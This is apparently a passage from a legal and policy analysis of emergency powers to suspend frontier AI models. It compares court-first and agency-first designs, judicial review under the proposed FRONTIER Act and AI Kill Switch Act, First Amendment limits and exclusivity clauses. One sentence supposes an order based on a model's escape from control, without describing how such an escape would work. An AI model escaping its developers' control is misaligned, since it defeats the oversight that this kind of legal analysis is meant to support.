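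Warren's reasoning suggests that few judges would want to be responsible for refusing a two-week pause if they heard a credible claim that a model could help cause an epidemic. Requiring court approval first might therefore delay an order by only hours in a clear emergency, but it might also protect developers less than Anthropic hopes.

Preparing the request could take longer than getting an answer. Commerce would need sworn statements from people who had tested the model, and writing the detailed reasons required by the draft would add to the work. Officials might also wait until they felt sure of winning, as lawyers at the Drug Enforcement Administration appear to have done with immediate suspensions.

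Contested cases move more slowly. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic waited 17 days for its preliminary injunction. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reports that Judge Lin paused the injunction for seven days so the government could appeal. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer that lost could ask for the same delay. If the judge agreed, a model the court had just found dangerous would keep running for another week. Congress should therefore make suspension orders take effect immediately.

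### The case for asking a judge first

Cimino calls the power to halt a model "substantial" and wants to guard against its abuse. He argues that a court should apply a meaningful standard, but one low enough for the government to use the power when it needs to. He compares the procedure to how the government handles urgent workplace and chemical dangers.

Both comparisons are fair but incomplete. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the EPA also goes to a federal court to stop an imminently hazardous chemical, although the agency has some power to make emergency rules.

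The events of 2026 give Anthropic a good reason to want a neutral decision before it loses business. Three days after the June export controls took effect, law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the government's legal authority was plausible but the facts were still unclear. If Commerce had needed a judge's approval, it would have had to put at least some of those facts in a sworn statement before Fable 5 went offline.

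The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record in the Pentagon case "slim" on the first page of its August ruling. A judge who saw that record before the restrictions took effect might have asked for more evidence.

Requiring a judge's approval first also makes the power harder to use as a threat, because the official would have to swear to a judge that the model poses a catastrophic risk, and the administration cannot fire a judge for disagreeing.

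A court order also has practical advantages for the government. A company that disobeys one risks being held in contempt, and the judge can raise the fines until it complies. Hospitals and other customers may accept a sudden loss of service more readily if a judge has reviewed the evidence.

### The case for letting the agency act first

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, wants the government to take a model down first and argue about it later. He thinks weighing harms against benefits makes sense for ordinary dangers, such as those from workplaces and chemicals, but a mistake with frontier AI could be impossible to undo. He also thinks the June controls showed that officials already have this power in practice, and that a formal version with a quick court challenge would be much better than the improvised one.

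His argument is strongest for irreversible steps such as publishing a model's weights, where even a short delay could make the order pointless. It is weaker for a flaw in a hosted service that has been available for months, because waiting one more day for a judge would usually add little risk.

Supporters of agency-first orders can also argue that federal judges are generalists who lack technical expertise. Without any duty to defer to the agency, a judge would have to settle technical disputes like the one in June over Amazon's findings. The developer could send the engineers who built the model, while Commerce might depend heavily on an evaluator that the developer had chosen and paid. Mowshowitz warns that this evaluator may be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

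Judges can appoint their own experts, but they would have little time to find one in an emergency. It would be better for Commerce to have its own testers. Commerce would need them just as much under the FRONTIER Act, because a Secretary of Commerce is unlikely to know more about jailbreaks than a judge does.

Secret evidence is a less convincing reason to avoid courts. Federal judges can read classified material in private, and ordinary district judges sit on the court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance. The harder problem is how the developer can answer evidence it cannot see, but that problem also arises at a hearing inside Commerce.

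#### A rule written by a company it would bind

Many critics distrust the draft because it came from Anthropic. The company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Hashim concludes that the company's business interests won out over its safety concerns. The journalist Kelsey Piper thinks Anthropic is terrified of an executive branch that could make it stop at will.

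Their criticism is stronger for the court procedure than for the threshold, which uses the same figures as California law and the FRONTIER Act. A judge's approval, which the FRONTIER Act does not require, is an added protection that would directly benefit Anthropic and its competitors.

Anthropic is still asking for more government power than its main rival, OpenAI, is. Stanciuc reports that the recommendations OpenAI sent California on October 20 backed shutdown controls and in-house auditors but not court orders to block risky models. If Anthropic only wanted to avoid being stopped, it could have taken the same position.

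### What mines and workplaces show

Two Labor Department agencies already operate under different rules on whether a court must approve an emergency order first. Under 30 U.S.C. 817, a federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger must order the operator to remove everyone from the affected area except those needed to deal with the hazard. The order takes effect immediately, without court approval, and the operator can challenge it afterwards before an independent commission.

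A federal workplace inspector cannot issue a suspension order. Under 29 U.S.C. 662, the inspector warns the employer and the workers and recommends that the Secretary of Labor go to court. The judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing from the employer, but that order can last no more than five days, rather than the usual 14.

The Secretary, unlike a mine inspector, has to convince a judge. Mowshowitz still calls this arrangement acting first "with a fig leaf", and he is right that the employer may have no chance to object before the order.

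Mine inspectors routinely issue these orders, sometimes hundreds in a year. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rarely asks a court for one. Employers usually fix the hazard or move their workers once an inspector warns them, partly because they know a court case and penalties may follow.

A large difference in the number of orders would be likely even if both agencies had the same power, so these figures do not prove that a court-first rule discourages officials. The law requires inspectors to visit every underground mine at least four times a year, while OSHA and its state partners cover millions of workplaces and do not inspect most of them in a given year. Underground mines also have hazards, such as methane and unstable roofs, that can kill many people in seconds.

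A mistaken order to a mine also does much less harm than mistakenly suspending a popular AI model would. An inspector may close one tunnel or stop one machine until somebody fixes it, perhaps within the hour. But frontier developers, like mines and unlike ordinary workplaces, are few enough for the government to inspect each one regularly, so officials could often have evidence ready before they needed an order.

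California allows a closer comparison of the designs because its state inspectors cover the same kinds of workplace as OSHA. They can immediately prohibit the use of a dangerous machine or building without court approval, and employers who object can get a hearing within 24 hours. Immediate orders can therefore work outside mining, at least with a quick hearing.

The workplace law also lets a worker at risk ask a judge to compel the Secretary of Labor to seek a court order if the Secretary has arbitrarily failed to do so. Anthropic's draft gives only Commerce the right to request a suspension, and press accounts mention no similar remedy if Commerce fails to act. Nagle (2026), in *Just the Docs*, reports that four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in November to freeze frontier development. Letting every such group use an emergency procedure would invite abuse,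 but Congress could at least require Commerce to explain to the court why it had not acted on an evaluator's warning.

### Acting at once and going to a judge within days

A compromise would let the agency suspend a model immediately but require it to ask a judge within a few days to keep the order in force. If the agency missed the deadline or the judge refused, the developer could restart the model.

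Congress considered a similar power for workplaces in 1970. The Supreme Court recounted in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980) that the Senate's bill would have let Labor Department officials temporarily close all or part of a plant in an emergency. The idea met strong opposition, and negotiators from the two chambers dropped it.

The 1970 air pollution law used in Birmingham required the EPA to get a court order first. In 1977, Congress let the EPA issue its own emergency order if going to court would take too long, but the order lasted only 24 hours unless the agency filed a case. In 1990, Congress extended the 24-hour limit to 60 days. If the EPA files in time, its order continues for another 14 days, or longer if the court allows.

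On May 14, 2021, the EPA used this power to order a halt at the Limetree Bay refinery on St. Croix, in the U.S. Virgin Islands, after accidents there had sprayed nearby homes with oil. The government went to court on July 12, almost at the end of the 60 days. Officials may well use most of the time a law gives them, so a suspension power for AI should set a much shorter deadline.

Surveillance law allows the Attorney General, in an emergency, to authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent before a judge approves it. They must inform a judge at the time and apply for an order within seven days, and the surveillance must stop if the judge refuses.

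A workable version for AI might give Commerce three days to file and the judge another two to make a first decision. In that decision, the judge would consider only whether the evidence justified keeping the restrictions during fuller testing. The agency could then hold its own hearing. Under this procedure, a judge would have had Commerce's evidence by June 17, when Fable 5 had been offline for five days instead of 18.

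#### How long is it worth waiting for a judge?

Suppose again that a full suspension costs $100 million a day, so it is worth ordering only if it prevents at least that much expected harm. Suppose also that a judge would correctly refuse one request in eight, and that waiting for the ruling delays the suspension but doesn't shorten it.

Under the middle design, each mistaken suspension would last five days and cost $500 million, or $62.5 million per request when averaged over all eight requests. A court-first rule avoids this cost, but every day of waiting adds at least $100 million in expected harm, so the rule does better only if getting a judge's approval adds less than about 15 hours, including the time Commerce needs to prepare its request.

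The answer changes if officials often misuse the power. If a judge would refuse half of all requests, mistaken suspensions would cost an average of $250 million per request, and it would be worth waiting up to two and a half days for a ruling. Disagreement over court approval is therefore partly about how far to trust officials.

These figures leave out the risk that a judge wrongly refuses a justified order, which could do far more harm than a few days' lost sales. They also leave out the risk that a vindictive official permanently damages a company in five days, or wins a concession before the judge rules. Even so, the middle design seems the best general choice, because it lets the government act quickly when it needs to and gives the developer an independent decision within a week. Congress could require approval beforehand for less urgent cases, such as a weakness that officials have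 known about for months.

A judge on day five would have much the same incomplete evidence as the officials had, and might approve nearly every request. For the early review to be worthwhile, the agency would have to give the judge the test results that contradict its case as well as the evidence it relied on, and return to the same judge when more results arrived.

### The European Union's agency-first power

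The European Commission, the EU's executive, can already act against a general-purpose AI model without a court's approval. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets it request, "where necessary and appropriate", that a provider restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

Although the Act calls this a request, a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent is about eleven days' revenue, so a company might risk the fine to keep a very profitable model on sale.

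The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and can make any safety commitments it offers legally binding. The provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, but the Commission can shorten or skip this step in urgent cases. The provider can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court. Filing the case does not suspend the measure, but the provider can ask for an interim order suspending it.

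The Commission's power under Article 93 is broader than the FRONTIER Act's in that it requires no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage for a withdrawal. But it is also narrower, because restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern a model's availability on the market. The article does not expressly let the Commission stop training or a developer's internal use, so it might not cover an unreleased model like the one in the Hugging Face attack.

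The Commission gained these enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and does not appear to have used Article 93 to restrict or remove a model. Four months is too short to tell whether the Commission is reluctant to act or whether the possibility of a withdrawal is enough to make providers cooperate.

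## Judicial review after an order is issued

When officials can suspend a model without a judge's approval, courts can correct mistakes only afterwards. The FRONTIER Act bars most court challenges until the Secretary of Commerce issues a final order, which may be 45 days after the model goes offline. The AI Kill Switch Act lets a company go to court immediately but gives judges almost no instructions.

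### The FRONTIER Act's route to court

#### Provisional orders

Under the House of Representatives' text, a provisional order is not "final agency action", the kind of decision companies can ordinarily challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act. No court may review, suspend or limit a provisional order until a final order follows, except to hear certain constitutional claims.

This rule lets officials spend the first weeks testing the model instead of preparing for court. It also gives the Commerce Department a chance to correct its mistakes at the expedited hearing. But for up to 45 days, judges ordinarily cannot review whether the Secretary had any evidence.

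The bar on judicial review may be permanent for some orders. Courts can review a provisional order once a final order exists, but many provisional orders will never lead to one, because the developer fixes the problem or the Secretary lets the order lapse. Read literally, the bill never allows an ordinary challenge in those cases. A Secretary who expected to lose in court could suspend a model for 45 days, then let the order lapse without ever having to defend it. Congress could prevent this by allowing a lawsuit as soon as a provisional order ends, however it ends.

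Pesticide law takes the opposite approach. Under 7 U.S.C. 136d(c), a manufacturer can immediately challenge an emergency suspension in federal district court, before the EPA holds a hearing. The judge considers only whether the agency acted arbitrarily, abused its discretion or broke the required procedure. If the manufacturer wins, the court pauses the suspension until the agency makes its final decision. The lawsuit and the agency's hearing can run at the same time.

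Dow Chemical used this route in 1979, after the EPA suspended some of the main uses of the weedkiller 2,4,5-T. A study had linked forest spraying in Oregon with miscarriages. Judge James Harvey upheld the suspension about six weeks after the agency announced it. He wrote that he would not have ordered it himself on that evidence but could not substitute his judgment for the agency's.

Early review of this kind would mainly catch orders that lack serious evidence or explanation. It would take officials some time, but the model would stay offline unless a judge decided otherwise, so the FRONTIER Act could adopt the pesticide rule at little risk to the public.

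#### One court in Washington

Every ordinary challenge to a final order goes to the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Using a single court lets it build up experience with AI cases and avoids conflicting rulings like those in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, where courts in San Francisco and Washington disagreed about the same events. But a mistake by the Washington courts would affect every developer. No other appeals court could disagree, and disagreements between appeals courts are one of the main reasons the Supreme Court takes a case.

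The bill does not limit the right to sue to the developer. Under general administrative law, a cloud company or hospital that lost access to a model could probably challenge a final order if it showed that the order harmed interests the Act was meant to protect or regulate. Being able to sue would partly make up for having no right to a hearing at Commerce.

The court must set a schedule within 10 days of the filing and expedite the case "to the greatest possible extent", but it has no deadline for judgment. The scheduling rule keeps the court from neglecting the case, and the lack of a deadline for judgment gives the judge time to understand difficult evidence. However, delay favours the government because the order stays in force while the case is pending. Congress could set a 45-day target for judgment and let the judge exceed it with written reasons.

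#### Suspending an order during the case

Filing a lawsuit does not suspend an emergency order. This is the usual rule for government decisions, and it is sensible here because a developer could otherwise restart a dangerous model by suing.

A judge can normally grant a stay, which suspends a decision while the case continues. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the Supreme Court listed four factors: whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, how a stay would affect other people, and what the public interest requires.

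The FRONTIER Act seems to require more than a likelihood of success for a stay. The court may "set aside, limit, suspend, or stay" a final order only if it determines that the order *is* arbitrary or unlawful. Read literally, this means a developer that would probably win could not get a stay until it had won, when it would no longer need one. A judge might avoid this result by treating a preliminary conclusion as enough, especially since another paragraph of the Act assumes that the court can grant a stay after a case is filed. The drafters may have combined temporary and permanent relief in one sentence without noticing the effect.

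Congress set a clearer limit on court remedies in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which became law on December 3, 2026, and restricts what judges can do about faulty infrastructure permits. National Law Review's *Top Ten Things to Know About BAAJA* explains that for some claims a challenger can still get a preliminary injunction by showing a substantial likelihood of a violation, irreparable harm, a favourable balance of interests and a benefit to the public. A similar test would suit AI orders, because the judge would have to consider the danger of restarting the model as well as the developer's losses.

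A developer that wins its case may not get its model back immediately. When a decision is badly explained but may still be justified, judges sometimes leave it in force and return it to the agency for correction. The new permitting law makes this the normal remedy for certain errors and gives agencies up to 180 days to correct them. The FRONTIER Act does not mention the practice, so a judge might use it. A correction period of 90 days would last as long as an entire final order.

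#### Appeals and penalties

The losing side has 30 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit, half the usual period for cases involving the federal government. The bill mentions only appeals from final judgments. General federal law also allows a party to appeal when a judge grants or refuses a preliminary injunction, and the bill does not clearly remove that right. A sentence clarifying this would prevent a dispute about it during an emergency.

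In an enforcement action, nobody can contest the validity of a final order. Without this rule, a developer could ignore an order, keep earning money from the model and wait until the Attorney General sued to argue that the order was wrong. The developer must instead obey the order and bring its own case to challenge it. The rule is harsher on those who had no real chance to bring a case, such as a cloud company that learned of the order the day before allegedly violating it.

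### What the AI Kill Switch Act provides

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' text, a company has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review an order. It does not have to wait for a final order or seek reconsideration first. The case also skips the district court, where proceedings can take months.

A company that seeks reconsideration may have to wait for the answer before going to court, because the D.C. Circuit ordinarily does not allow a party to ask an agency to reconsider a decision and challenge it in court at the same time. The wait would be only about a week.

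The bill does not set a standard of review, require the court to expedite the case or mention stays. General law would probably fill these gaps. The court would apply the arbitrary-and-capricious standard and could stay the order under the test in *Nken*.

A larger problem is that appeals courts do not normally hear witnesses. They rely on the documents the agency had when it decided, and there may be few of these if the agency held no hearing and gave no written reasons. The judges might therefore receive a short order, a few incident reports and conflicting descriptions of the technology from each side's lawyers. They could send the case back to the agency for a better explanation, but this would use up the time saved by going directly to an appeals court.

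The bill gives only the company under the order an express right to seek review. It does not specify whether the company can dispute the order's validity if the government later sues to enforce it.

### How closely a judge would look

The FRONTIER Act uses the arbitrary-and-capricious standard, a fairly light standard of review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*, courts applying it generally examine the agency's record and ask whether its analysis was unreasonable, unsupported or unlawful. The Supreme Court explained in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) that an agency must consider the important parts of the problem and rationally explain how the evidence supports its decision.

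Judges are especially reluctant to overrule an agency's scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about the long-term storage of nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to defer most when an agency makes predictions in its field at the frontiers of science. Forecasts about AI models seem to fit that description, but a developer could argue that Commerce has much less experience with dangerous models than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had with reactors.

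Two other standards are common. Under the *substantial evidence* standard, the judge asks whether the record contains enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach the agency's conclusion. For purely factual disputes, the D.C. Circuit has treated this as nearly the same as the arbitrary-and-capricious test. Under *de novo* review, the judge makes a fresh decision without deferring to the agency. Anthropic's draft would require de novo review.

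#### One case under three standards

In a hypothetical test, Commerce gives 40 volunteers a harmless laboratory task resembling one step in making a pathogen. Twelve of the 20 who use the model succeed, compared with eight of the 20 who don't. Even if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about one time in six.

The developer tests 200 people and finds almost no effect. Of the 100 who use the model, 43 succeed, compared with 41 of the other 100. The Secretary relies on the Commerce study and explains that the developer's volunteers had only half as much time with the model as the participants in that study.

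| Standard | What the judge asks | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary and capricious | Did the Secretary consider both studies and give a sensible reason for preferring one? | The Secretary wins |
| Substantial evidence | Could a reasonable person reach this conclusion from the whole record? | The Secretary probably wins, though the small study makes it closer |
| Fresh decision by the judge | Which evidence is more convincing? | The developer probably wins, unless the shorter time explains its result |

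The result under the first standard would change if the Secretary had ignored the developer's study, or if the explanation were false and both groups had had equal time. A careless order could fail under any of the three standards, and an order supported by overwhelming evidence should survive all of them, so the choice of standard matters most when the evidence conflicts and officials have done their work properly.

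An agency must still explain its decisions when it acts under a declared emergency. Courthouse News' *Judge foils feds' attempt to fast-track Nebraska transmission line construction* reports that Judge Nina Wang blocked the government from using President Trump's energy emergency to shorten the environmental review of a 226-mile power line. She found that officials had overlooked an important part of the problem and had not adequately explained their decision. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a delayed power line is much less alarming than an uncontrolled AI model.

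A court applying the light standard can also find that an agency's stated reason is false. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Secretary's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that it was contrived. Courts usually review only the agency's own documents, but the challengers in that case had obtained further evidence about how the decision was made. A developer with no leaked email or public threat to cite might never obtain such evidence.

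#### What *Loper Bright* changed

Judges now decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. For 40 years, under a rule known as *Chevron* deference, they had accepted an agency's interpretation if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges can still consider an agency's view, and Congress can still leave some decisions to an agency's discretion.

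The change could matter a great deal for the FRONTIER Act's trigger. The judge would largely defer to the Secretary on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, which is a question of fact, but not on whether "imminent" means that the disaster itself must be close, which is a question of law. A developer could therefore lose every argument about the evidence and still win if the judge found that the Secretary had applied the wrong definition.

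"Material" is harder to classify. A court might decide what kind of risk the word covers but let the Secretary judge whether a particular risk is large enough. The first few cases would probably settle much of this, so officials would have good reason to use their first order against a clear danger.

### Can Congress restrict the courts this much?

Congress has wide power to choose which court hears a case and when. The Supreme Court has accepted some severe limits on judicial review, usually because the person affected had another real opportunity to be heard.

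#### Punishment under an order the defendant cannot contest

In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Albert Yakus for selling beef above a wartime price limit. The law barred him from arguing at trial that the limit was invalid. He could have protested to the price administrator within 60 days and then gone to a special court, but he did not.

*Yakus* supports the FRONTIER Act's rule on enforcing final orders, since a developer can challenge a final order as soon as the Secretary issues it. But the Court decided *Yakus* during World War II, and later judges have been wary of extending it. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Court held that the government could not base a criminal charge on an earlier deportation order if the defendants had been denied any meaningful court review of it.

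That decision would make it harder to prosecute someone for violating a provisional order. The defendant could face up to 10 years in prison, although no court could review the order at the time and perhaps none ever would. A judge would very probably insist on examining the order before allowing a conviction.

The enforcement rule is also ambiguous. It applies in "an action" under the penalty provisions, a term lawyers ordinarily use for a civil lawsuit, so a criminal defendant could argue that it does not cover prosecutions. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Court held that defendants in civil enforcement cases can normally dispute an agency's reading of the law unless Congress has clearly ruled it out. The FRONTIER Act rules it out for final orders, but the AI Kill Switch Act does not, so a company sued by the government under the AI Kill Switch Act could probably dispute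 the agency's reading.

#### Waiting for the agency to finish

*Thunder Basin Coal v. Reich* (1994) helps the government defend the bar on early review. A mining company asked a district court to stop officials from enforcing a rule about who could represent its workers. The Supreme Court held that the company had to use the Mine Act's procedure, which led first to an independent commission and then to an appeals court, where the company could still get a proper hearing.

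The same reasoning applies to a provisional order that leads to a final order within a few weeks, but it applies poorly when the order lapses and the promised court review never happens. The FRONTIER Act also has no equivalent of the independent commission.

*Axon v. FTC* (2023) allows some companies to go to court earlier. Axon claimed that the Federal Trade Commission's judges were unconstitutionally protected from dismissal and that the agency should not both prosecute and judge a case. The Supreme Court let it sue before the agency's proceeding had ended, because being subjected to an illegitimate proceeding was itself an injury that a later appeal could not undo. An AI developer could similarly argue that the FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary unconstitutional powers. It could not use *Axon* merely to argue that the Secretary had misread a test.

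#### Removing constitutional claims

*Webster v. Doe* (1988) arose when the CIA dismissed an employee who had told it that he was gay. The law let the director dismiss any employee when he considered it advisable in the national interest. The Court held that judges could not review that decision under ordinary administrative law, but that the employee could still bring constitutional claims. It would accept that Congress had meant to bar constitutional claims only if the law made that very clear.

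The FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary of Commerce much less freedom than the CIA director had, because it defines catastrophic risk and requires a written finding. A statutory definition also mattered in *Renewable NW v. Hegseth*. The Pentagon reviews whether construction projects such as wind farms pose an "unacceptable risk to the national security", a phrase Congress had defined. The court refused to treat the review as "a black box" and granted a preliminary injunction. Likewise, the Secretary could not avoid ordinary review of a final order just by citing national security.

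### Does the saving clause cover retaliation?

The FRONTIER Act preserves developers' early access to the courts for claims that "this section, or the structure or authority of the Secretary under this Act" violates the Constitution. A claim that Congress gave the Secretary too much power clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a developer can use the clause to argue that a particular order punished it for criticising the administration.

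On the narrow reading, the clause does not cover retaliation claims, because a developer alleging retaliation usually accepts that the Act is valid and objects to how an official used it. The bill refers to an "emergency order" many times but does not mention orders in this clause. The words "structure or authority" also resemble descriptions of the kind of claim the Court allowed in *Axon*, which suggests that the drafters had broad challenges in mind.

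On the wider reading, a developer could claim that section 8 is unconstitutional *as applied* to it, because the Constitution gives no Secretary authority to punish protected speech. Courts regularly hear challenges to how an otherwise valid law is applied. The paragraph's unqualified heading, "Constitutional claims", supports this reading, as does *Webster*, under which judges should not assume that Congress has barred such claims.

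The government would answer that the narrow reading only postpones the claim. In *Elgin v. Department of the Treasury* (2012), the Court held that the strict rule from *Webster* does not apply when Congress sends a constitutional claim to a particular court instead of barring it. Once there is a final order, the developer can argue in Washington that it was retaliatory, because an order that violates the First Amendment is "not in accordance with law".

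That answer works only if a final order follows. If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse, the narrow reading could leave the developer unable to challenge it in any court, which would give a judge good reason to prefer the wider reading. The narrow reading fits the text somewhat better, but the wider reading is easier to reconcile with the Court's decisions.

The difference would also affect where the developer could sue. The clause preserves the jurisdiction of any federal court, so a company with a qualifying claim could sue in San Francisco, where Anthropic won its retaliation case against the Pentagon. A company without such a claim would have to wait for the court in Washington.

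There is a reasonable case for keeping the exception small. Nearly every suspended developer will have criticised some government policy, and lawyers would look for evidence of retaliation each time. A court inquiry into officials' motives could distract them during a real emergency. But a judge does not have to suspend an order just because a developer alleges retaliation. Under *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), the government can also defeat such a claim by proving that it would have made the same decision without the protected speech.

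Congress could settle the matter by adding "or an order issued under it" to the clause. It could also require strong initial evidence of retaliation before a developer can question officials or obtain their private messages.

### The free-speech argument

A developer might argue that suspending its model is a prior restraint, meaning the government stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. If so, the First Amendment requires much quicker court review than the FRONTIER Act provides.

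In the main case, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), Ronald Freedman had shown a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because Maryland's law could leave a cinema waiting too long for a judge's decision. The Court held that a censor who wanted to ban a film had to go to court quickly and prove that the law did not protect the film. Any ban before the judge ruled could last only for a short, fixed period.

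In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Court applied these rules to customs officers who had seized allegedly obscene pictures. It gave the government 14 days to start a court case and the court 60 days to finish it. The FRONTIER Act would not meet that standard because the developer has to start the case and may have to wait 45 days to do so, and the court has no deadline for deciding.

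#### Is a model's output speech?

The *Freedman* rules apply only if a suspension restricts protected speech, and courts have not settled whether it does. A language model produces essays, advice and computer code, and its users have their own right to receive information. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as expression. A developer could argue that it makes similar choices when it decides what to train a model on and which requests the model should refuse.

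The argument against First Amendment protection for a model's answers is that nobody at the company writes most of them or sees them before the user does. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) whether a platform still expresses itself when it leaves content moderation decisions to an AI tool. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a boy who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida declined at that early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech.

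Software can also be both speech and a tool. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld restrictions on distributing it because of what the program did when run.

How much the First Amendment limits an order may depend on what the order restricts. Stopping AI agents from breaking into other companies' computers restricts conduct, so the First Amendment would probably offer little protection against it. Stopping a model from answering questions about pathogens is much closer to censorship, because the subject of the answer determines whether the user can see it. Restricting the publication of a model's weights falls somewhere in between. Weights can be published like a document, but almost nobody reads them, and their main use is to run the model.

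Even if outputs are speech, the government could argue that an order targets a dangerous ability rather than an opinion. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a park permit system did not need the full *Freedman* procedure because permits did not depend on what the speakers wanted to say. The government's argument would be good for an order based on a model's escape from control, but weaker for a ban on particular answers.

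Congress can act before the courts settle these questions. If it required Commerce to take each order to a judge within a few days, the procedure would be much closer to what *Freedman* requires, and an order would be less likely to fail because of a dispute about the nature of AI output.

### When an order ends before the case does

A final order lasts 90 days, and few lawsuits get through two courts in that time. The dates in this example assume both courts rule quickly.

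| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 45 | The Secretary issues a final order and the developer sues |
| 55 | The district court sets a schedule |
| 85 | The judge hears arguments |
| 105 | The judge upholds the order |
| 115 | The developer appeals |
| 135 | The final order lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |
| 175 | The appeals court rules |

The appeals court rules 40 days after the order has ended. If the Secretary has renewed the order, the appeal still concerns the original, and the developer may need to challenge the renewal separately.

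The example may be optimistic. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to rule on Anthropic's petition in the Pentagon dispute, despite the urgency.

The Energy Department's emergency orders keeping old power plants open raise the same problem, because the department issues them for up to 90 days and then renews them. It first ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open in May 2025, and renewed the order in August and November. No appeals court had ruled on the first order by the end of 2025. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) argues that the legal basis for such orders is weak.

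#### How fast the TikTok case moved

The TikTok litigation of 2024 and 2025 shows what courts can do under a deadline. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban the app in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it by January 19, 2025. The law required challengers to go directly to the D.C. Circuit.

TikTok sued on May 7, 2024. The court heard arguments in September and upheld the law on December 6. The Supreme Court agreed on December 18 to take the case, heard arguments on January 10, 2025, and upheld the law on January 17, two days before the deadline. It assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech.

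The Supreme Court took only 30 days in the TikTok case, but the whole litigation took 255. At that pace, the Secretary of Commerce would have had to renew a 90-day order twice to keep it in force until the litigation ended. The app also stayed available during the litigation, an advantage that a suspended developer would lack. The dispute was mainly about law and national security policy, and no judge had to decide whether a new technology could do what the government feared.

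#### Cases about expired orders

Federal courts normally dismiss a case as *moot* when the order has ended and a ruling would no longer affect anyone. A government could exploit this rule by issuing short orders that each end before an appeals court can rule.

In *Southern Pacific Terminal v. ICC* (1911), which concerned an agency order that had expired during the litigation, the Supreme Court recognised an exception that lets courts still decide a dispute that is "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The challenger must show that such orders normally expire before a court case can finish, and that it can reasonably expect to face the same action again.

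A 90-day order should easily pass the first part, since the Court held in *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016) that even two years was too short to complete judicial review. The second part depends on the facts. A developer would have a stronger argument if the Secretary has already renewed its order once, or if it plans to release a similar model and disagrees with the Secretary about the meaning of "imminent". A company that has fixed an unusual bug and retired the model would have more difficulty.

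A slightly different rule applies if the Secretary lifts an order during a lawsuit. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government removed a man from its No Fly List and asked the court to dismiss his lawsuit. The Supreme Court refused because officials had not shown that they would not put him back on the list for the same reasons. A Secretary who lifted an order just before a hearing would face the same burden.

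These exceptions prevent a court from dismissing a case as moot, but they do not lift the bar on reviewing provisional orders, because they cannot give a court jurisdiction that Congress has withheld. The developer would still need a final order or a constitutional claim.

A developer that won after the order had ended would also benefit only to a limited extent. The court could declare the order unlawful, which would restrain the Secretary next time, but the FRONTIER Act would not repay the lost sales. Congress could at least let developers claim a small fixed sum for an unlawful order. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a claim for even a token payment can allow a case about a past violation to continue, so a modest award would let developers get a ruling without exposing the government to billions of dollars in claims.

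## Exclusivity clauses: making one legal route the only one

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both contain exclusivity clauses, which would make their own procedures the only lawful ones. The AI Kill Switch Act would still let officials use existing laws. The FRONTIER Act's clause is strict, but it applies only when officials act because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so it probably would not have stopped either of the 2026 actions.

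### What the FRONTIER Act's clause covers

The exclusivity clause, section 8(l) of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) text, makes section 8 the "exclusive means" by which federal officials may limit a developer's work with a frontier model on the ground that the work presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

#### Whose actions

The clause binds every federal department, agency, officer and employee, "including the President". Naming the President matters because courts do not assume that a law about government bodies applies to him. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the President, because Congress had not expressly included him. Without those words, a President who restricted a model in his own name could argue that the clause bound only his subordinates.

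The clause doesn't cover state officials, but it may cover federal judges, because they are officers of the United States in the constitutional sense. Four nonprofits sued in November to freeze frontier development. If a case like theirs came before a federal judge, the developers could argue that the clause barred the judge from ordering a freeze. The drafters were probably thinking only of the executive branch, and Congress could make that clear by adding the words "executive branch" to the clause.

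#### Which actions

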